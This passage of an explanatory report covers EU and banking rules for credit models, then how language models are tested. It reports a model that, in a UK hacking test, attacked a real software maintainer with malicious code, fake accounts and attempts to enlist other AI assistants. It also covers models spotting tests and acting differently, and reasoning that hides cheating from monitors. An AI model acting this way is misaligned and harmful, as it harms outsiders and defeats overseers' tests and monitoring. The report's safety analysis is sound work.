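| Routine use | The bank assigns trained staff who can override the model, monitors how it works, keeps its automatic logs for at least six months, and tells applicants that it uses the model. |
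| After release | The developer collects and analyses data on the model's performance for as long as it is in service. |
| Serious incident | The developer reports it to the authorities, normally within 15 days. |
| Adverse decision | The bank explains the model's role and the main elements of the decision if an affected applicant asks. |

Most of this is transparency, and the Act does not ban opaque models. The developer must document how the model works in general, but need not be able to trace every output. The bank's staff must be able to interpret outputs correctly, which may require some local explanation. The recruitment experiments, however, give little reason to expect staff to catch many errors. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, developers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure. Missed payments, for instance, may reflect illness or redundancy as much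 as unwillingness to pay.

A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination, even if no one is physically injured. A single mistaken refusal probably wouldn't count, but a model refusing people because of their ethnic origin could.

The applicant's right to an explanation applies even if a bank employee made the final decision using the model's output, so it covers cases that the GDPR misses. But the right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If other EU law already gives them an equivalent right, they have to use that instead.

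None of these duties lapses because a model has performed well. Some systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do only a minor preparatory task, but a system that profiles people, as a credit model does, never qualifies. Whatever its record, a model already on the market when the duties begin will generally stay outside them until its developer significantly changes its design. After a substantial change, the developer must assess the model again, however good its record, unless the developer planned and documented the change in the original assessment. The FDA allows much the same for medical devices.

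The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses that the Act lists by purpose, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The applicant's right to an explanation is in a separate chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either. Until then, refused applicants in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

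### What bank supervisors want to know

Bank supervisors are more willing to give up explanations. In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors, acknowledges that complex models have trouble meeting existing requirements for documentation, validation and independent review. It also warns that explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. But it suggests that supervisors may need to accept a less explainable model if it performs better, provided the bank assesses the risks properly and adds adequate safeguards.

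The paper is stricter about the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. It suggests that supervisors might allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set an *output floor*, a limit on how far a model can reduce the requirement. International banking rules already include a floor. Once they are fully in force, the risk-weighted total a bank uses can't be less than 72.5% of the total from a standard formula. If the formula gives €1,000 million in risk-weighted loans and the bank's models give €600 million, the bank has to use €725 million. The floor limits the damage from an overly optimistic model even if nobody can explain the model's error.

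American supervisors took a broader approach in guidance issued in 2011. They told banks to examine whether a model's design made sense as well as compare its predictions with actual results, and to keep monitoring it in use. They also wanted the model to be challenged by people who were independent of its developers and competent enough to find its faults.

Supervisors can give up explanations in return for performance because they mainly care whether the bank will survive its losses. The 100 good customers whom the model wrongly refused barely affect the bank's survival. A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisor with a capital floor and careful monitoring, and still have to tell a car loan applicant why it refused them.

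## Language models that behave well in tests

A credit model makes one kind of prediction from a fixed list of facts about each applicant, while a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt almost any task a person can describe in words. Developers train it to continue text, then to follow instructions. Many language models now work as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by running programs and visiting websites with little supervision. A language model can accumulate a very large track record within weeks of release, but that record is harder to interpret than a credit model's.

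A model's record mixes very different tasks. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that teachers planning lessons use a model quite differently from programmers, so an average over all users may describe neither group. They add that regulators have written down some definitions of fairness, but that safety is less well defined, so it is often unclear what to count as a failure.

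A typical test also has only hundreds or thousands of questions, while companies' models answer billions a day. If a model gives no bad answers on a test of 1,000 questions, then by the rule of three its rate of bad answers is probably below 3 in 1,000. A billion answers could still include up to three million bad ones.

Developers also replace their models often. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more on 9 November. None of these models was in use long enough to build a record like Waymo's before a newer one came out.

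A language model may detect from the text that it is being tested, and act differently. This problem hardly arises with X-ray models or medicines, since a tablet works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The theorem about X-ray models with identical test results also applies to language models if the hidden marker is a sign that the test is over.

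### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. Testers normally ask each question once and record whether the answer was bad. But a language model's answers are partly random, so a question that gets a safe answer the first time might get a dangerous one on the hundredth try. Jones and colleagues estimate each question's chance of getting a bad answer, either by asking it repeatedly or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. A question with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad answer would probably look safe in an ordinary test, but this method detects the risk.

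They then concentrate on the ten riskiest questions. A larger batch will usually contain a question riskier than any in the test, and the risk of the worst question tends to grow in a regular way. If *p* is the chance of a bad answer to the worst question in *n*, then roughly

−ln *p* = *C* / *n*^*k*,

where the tester works out *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest questions. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, which the tester extends to larger batches. In this invented example, −ln *p* halves whenever the batch grows tenfold:

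| Batch | −ln *p* | Chance of a bad answer to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 questions | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 questions (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 questions (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A tester who asked 1,000 questions once each would most likely see no bad answers. The tester could still infer from the near misses that 100,000 questions would probably include one that gets a bad answer more than a third of the time.

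Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the models and batch sizes, 72% were that close. The average forecast was off by a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large, but they mostly involved tiny probabilities. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the questions instead of the riskiest ten.

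The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A developer would most need a forecast when no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, and in those cases the error was 14 points.

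This work supports trusting tests, since it predicts unseen failures without explaining the model. But Jones and colleagues assume that future questions will be like those in the test, only more numerous. They checked their predictions on batches at most 1,000 times as large as the test, still far short of billions of questions, and they had to choose beforehand which behaviour to look for.

### The July 2026 incident

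In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring Mythos 5's hacking skills by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

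In the worst run, the model attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that the real target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers out of AISI's research systems.

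In its pre-release assessment that June, Anthropic had found Mythos 5's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The failure happened in about a fifth of AISI's runs, so it was not too rare to find. Forty-three runs were plenty to find it in the right situation, which AISI had set up to measure something else.

### What the replays showed

A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks, software periodically replaces the history of its work with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used one of these summaries to replay the incident for AISI. They edited the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue from there. Another program made up the websites' replies, so nothing reached the internet.

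The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four edits, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The other six models in this experiment, except Opus 5.5, also sometimes attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

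Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were frequently invalid. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid justifications only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it arose because training favoured completing tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

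They also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
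| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked in these tests, but their reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5 might if attacking were easier. OpenAI's newer, more capable models did attack more often, which fits this suspicion. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already warned that Astra attacked more than its two predecessors. The table also shows a wide gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had considered comparable. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before finishing.

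### Better behaviour or better recognition

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

Suppose two versions of a model never attack when they recognise a test, and attack 20% of the time when they don't. The old version recognises 5% of tests, so testers measure an attack rate of 0.95 × 20% = 19%. The new version recognises 95% of them, so testers measure 0.05 × 20% = 1%. The new version looks 19 times safer, but both versions attack 20% of the time in real use, provided neither mistakes real work for a test.

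Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model concludes that the websites it encounters are fake, it may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 drew a similar conclusion about a real person in July, so testers can't dismiss attacks on targets that a model describes as fake.

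Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the later Claude models' improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. Separating the runs in which a model mentions a test from the rest would settle only part of the question, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

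### Studying a model's internals before release

When Anthropic was preparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for release in September 2025, it checked whether the model recognized tests without writing that it did. A language model represents a concept, such as "this scenario is artificial", as a pattern of activity across many of its units. Anthropic's researchers found patterns that were stronger in test-like text than in realistic text and suppressed them during safety tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of these tests, so recognition had evidently contributed to its good results. Anthropic reported, however, that recognition did not explain all of the improvement over earlier models.

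Anthropic's researchers changed one thing and measured the effect, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. But suppressing a pattern may disturb other things in the network, so researchers also need to check what happens when they suppress unrelated patterns.

Later models recognised tests more often. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, internally suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so. For its newest models, Anthropic scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a definite choice. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the document that reports its safety tests, gives these shares of transcripts with such a score:

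| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card says little about how recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The choice it influenced might have been to remark that the scenario looked artificial, or it might have been not to attack anyone. Suppressing the relevant patterns, as Anthropic did in 2025, is one way to find out.

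### What changed the assessment of risk

Studying a model's internals can reveal what its text leaves out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode where Anthropic's tools detected reasoning about concealment that the model had not written down. But internal study does not seem to have caught everything before release. Anthropic gave a team 24 hours to examine Mythos Preview before its own staff could use it widely as an agent. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, reports that the team missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. This supports the staged argument's requirement for a period of supervised use.

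That April, Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had been coherently misaligned, the company's assessment would probably have detected it. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questioned in a post how reliable the assessment was. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the stated reason for the change was what models had done, not something researchers had found inside them. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", and Anthropic released both models despite the higher rating.

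### Amodei and Nanda on interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for studying models' internals. He hopes developers will eventually be able to examine models much as doctors scan patients. They would look for tendencies to deceive or seek power, try to correct them, and scan again. Amodei expects such checks to become part of deciding whether to release the most capable models, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He considers this urgent because models are improving quickly, and people may come to depend on very powerful ones before anyone understands them.

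Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, which developers keep separate from the training data. Training can teach a model to look well behaved, so a test of its behaviour may partly measure how well it learned to do that. A check on its internals is more independent, as long as developers don't use it to train the model.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that such a scan could provide much reassurance. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025, he argues that current tools capture only part of what happens in a network, so researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. Better tools would reduce this problem, but proving that something is absent from such a large system is very hard. He doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either. He would use interpretability as one layer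 of protection among several, for example to investigate strange behaviour or check whether a model recognises when it is being tested.

Amodei and Nanda therefore agree that developers should study a model's internals before release. They disagree about whether a clean result could ever be a strong reason to release it. The 2026 findings fit Nanda's view so far, since Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that Mythos 5 would attack strangers in a hacking test. But Amodei was describing tools he hoped to have by 2027, so the findings do not test his prediction. Several layers of checks also protect people less than they seem to if they all miss the same problem, as when two radiologists overlook the same cancers.

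Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This would explain why it answered questions about a harmful attack correctly but then continued the attack. If other models have the same weakness, developers deciding on a release may learn more from studying where good behaviour stops than from searching for hidden deception.

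### Keeping written reasoning readable

Most advanced language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, for as long as the model is in use. It offers a local explanation of each output without anyone having to study the network.

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable. They called the opportunity to monitor it "fragile" because developers may lose it unintentionally. Future models may do more of their reasoning without words, and training can change the text without changing the behaviour. That year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that monitors that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than monitors that saw only its actions. But when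 the researchers penalised the model heavily for reasoning about cheating, its reasoning mentioned cheating less while much of the cheating continued.

People who would give up readable reasoning can argue that a model that reasons without words might be faster or more capable, and that a false account of a model's reasoning is worse than none. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out what influenced their answers. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

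A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but doing a long task that way is much harder. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that written reasoning is a much better guide when a task is too difficult for the model to do without it. The July incident was a task of this kind, and AISI's researchers could follow Mythos 5's plans in detail. Järviniemi and colleagues say that the written reasoning was "crucial" to understanding the incident at all, although they could not independently verify it.

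Readable text can still mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the automated monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because Mythos 5's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The reasoning may also leave out the danger entirely. Depending on the model, it addressed possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked.

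The text is therefore more useful as a record than as an explanation to take at face value. Investigators of the Überlingen collision could compare the collision avoidance computer's data with the aircraft's actual movements. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a maintainer is a real person can see that a model's reasoning about him is wrong. Keeping such a record and letting others read it is a form of transparency that remains valuable even if the text is sometimes inaccurate.

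That depends on who is allowed to read the reasoning. AISI had the models' full reasoning and agreed with Anthropic that a small number of researchers at each organisation could see the unredacted transcripts. It is also sharing them with METR, an independent evaluation group. Most users of these models have no such access, so they have to rely on others to read the transcripts.

### Which explanations developers still need after release

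Some uses of interpretability end when a company releases a model. Developers may want to know whether the model's recognition that it was being tested distorted the pre-release results, or which training data caused a fault that they can still remove. They need to answer these questions only once for each version, but Anthropic had to deal with three new versions between 1 September and 9 November 2026.

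Monitoring has to continue, though much of it needs no explanation. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the riskiest questions users ask to see whether a model is getting closer to dangerous behaviour. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to set measurable limits and keep estimating the chance that a system is breaking them. Both proposals rely on statistics, but someone still has to decide what to measure, and an incident may show that the choice was wrong.

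Finding past failures mostly depends on keeping logs. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from other cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

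Investigators who find a failure need an explanation to decide what to repair. In those four incidents, a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, although the models had been told there was no connection. Correcting the configuration would prevent a repeat in the same test, but it would not correct a tendency to dismiss evidence that a target is real, and that tendency could cause harm wherever an agent has internet access.

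Organisations can also limit the damage without explaining a model's behaviour. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it has since tightened security and monitoring. The software maintainer stopped the July attack by refusing the code. Such barriers are probably the best protection when an agent doesn't need access to the outside world. They are weaker when people use an agent to send messages and change software, because blocking all its harmful actions would also block much of its work.
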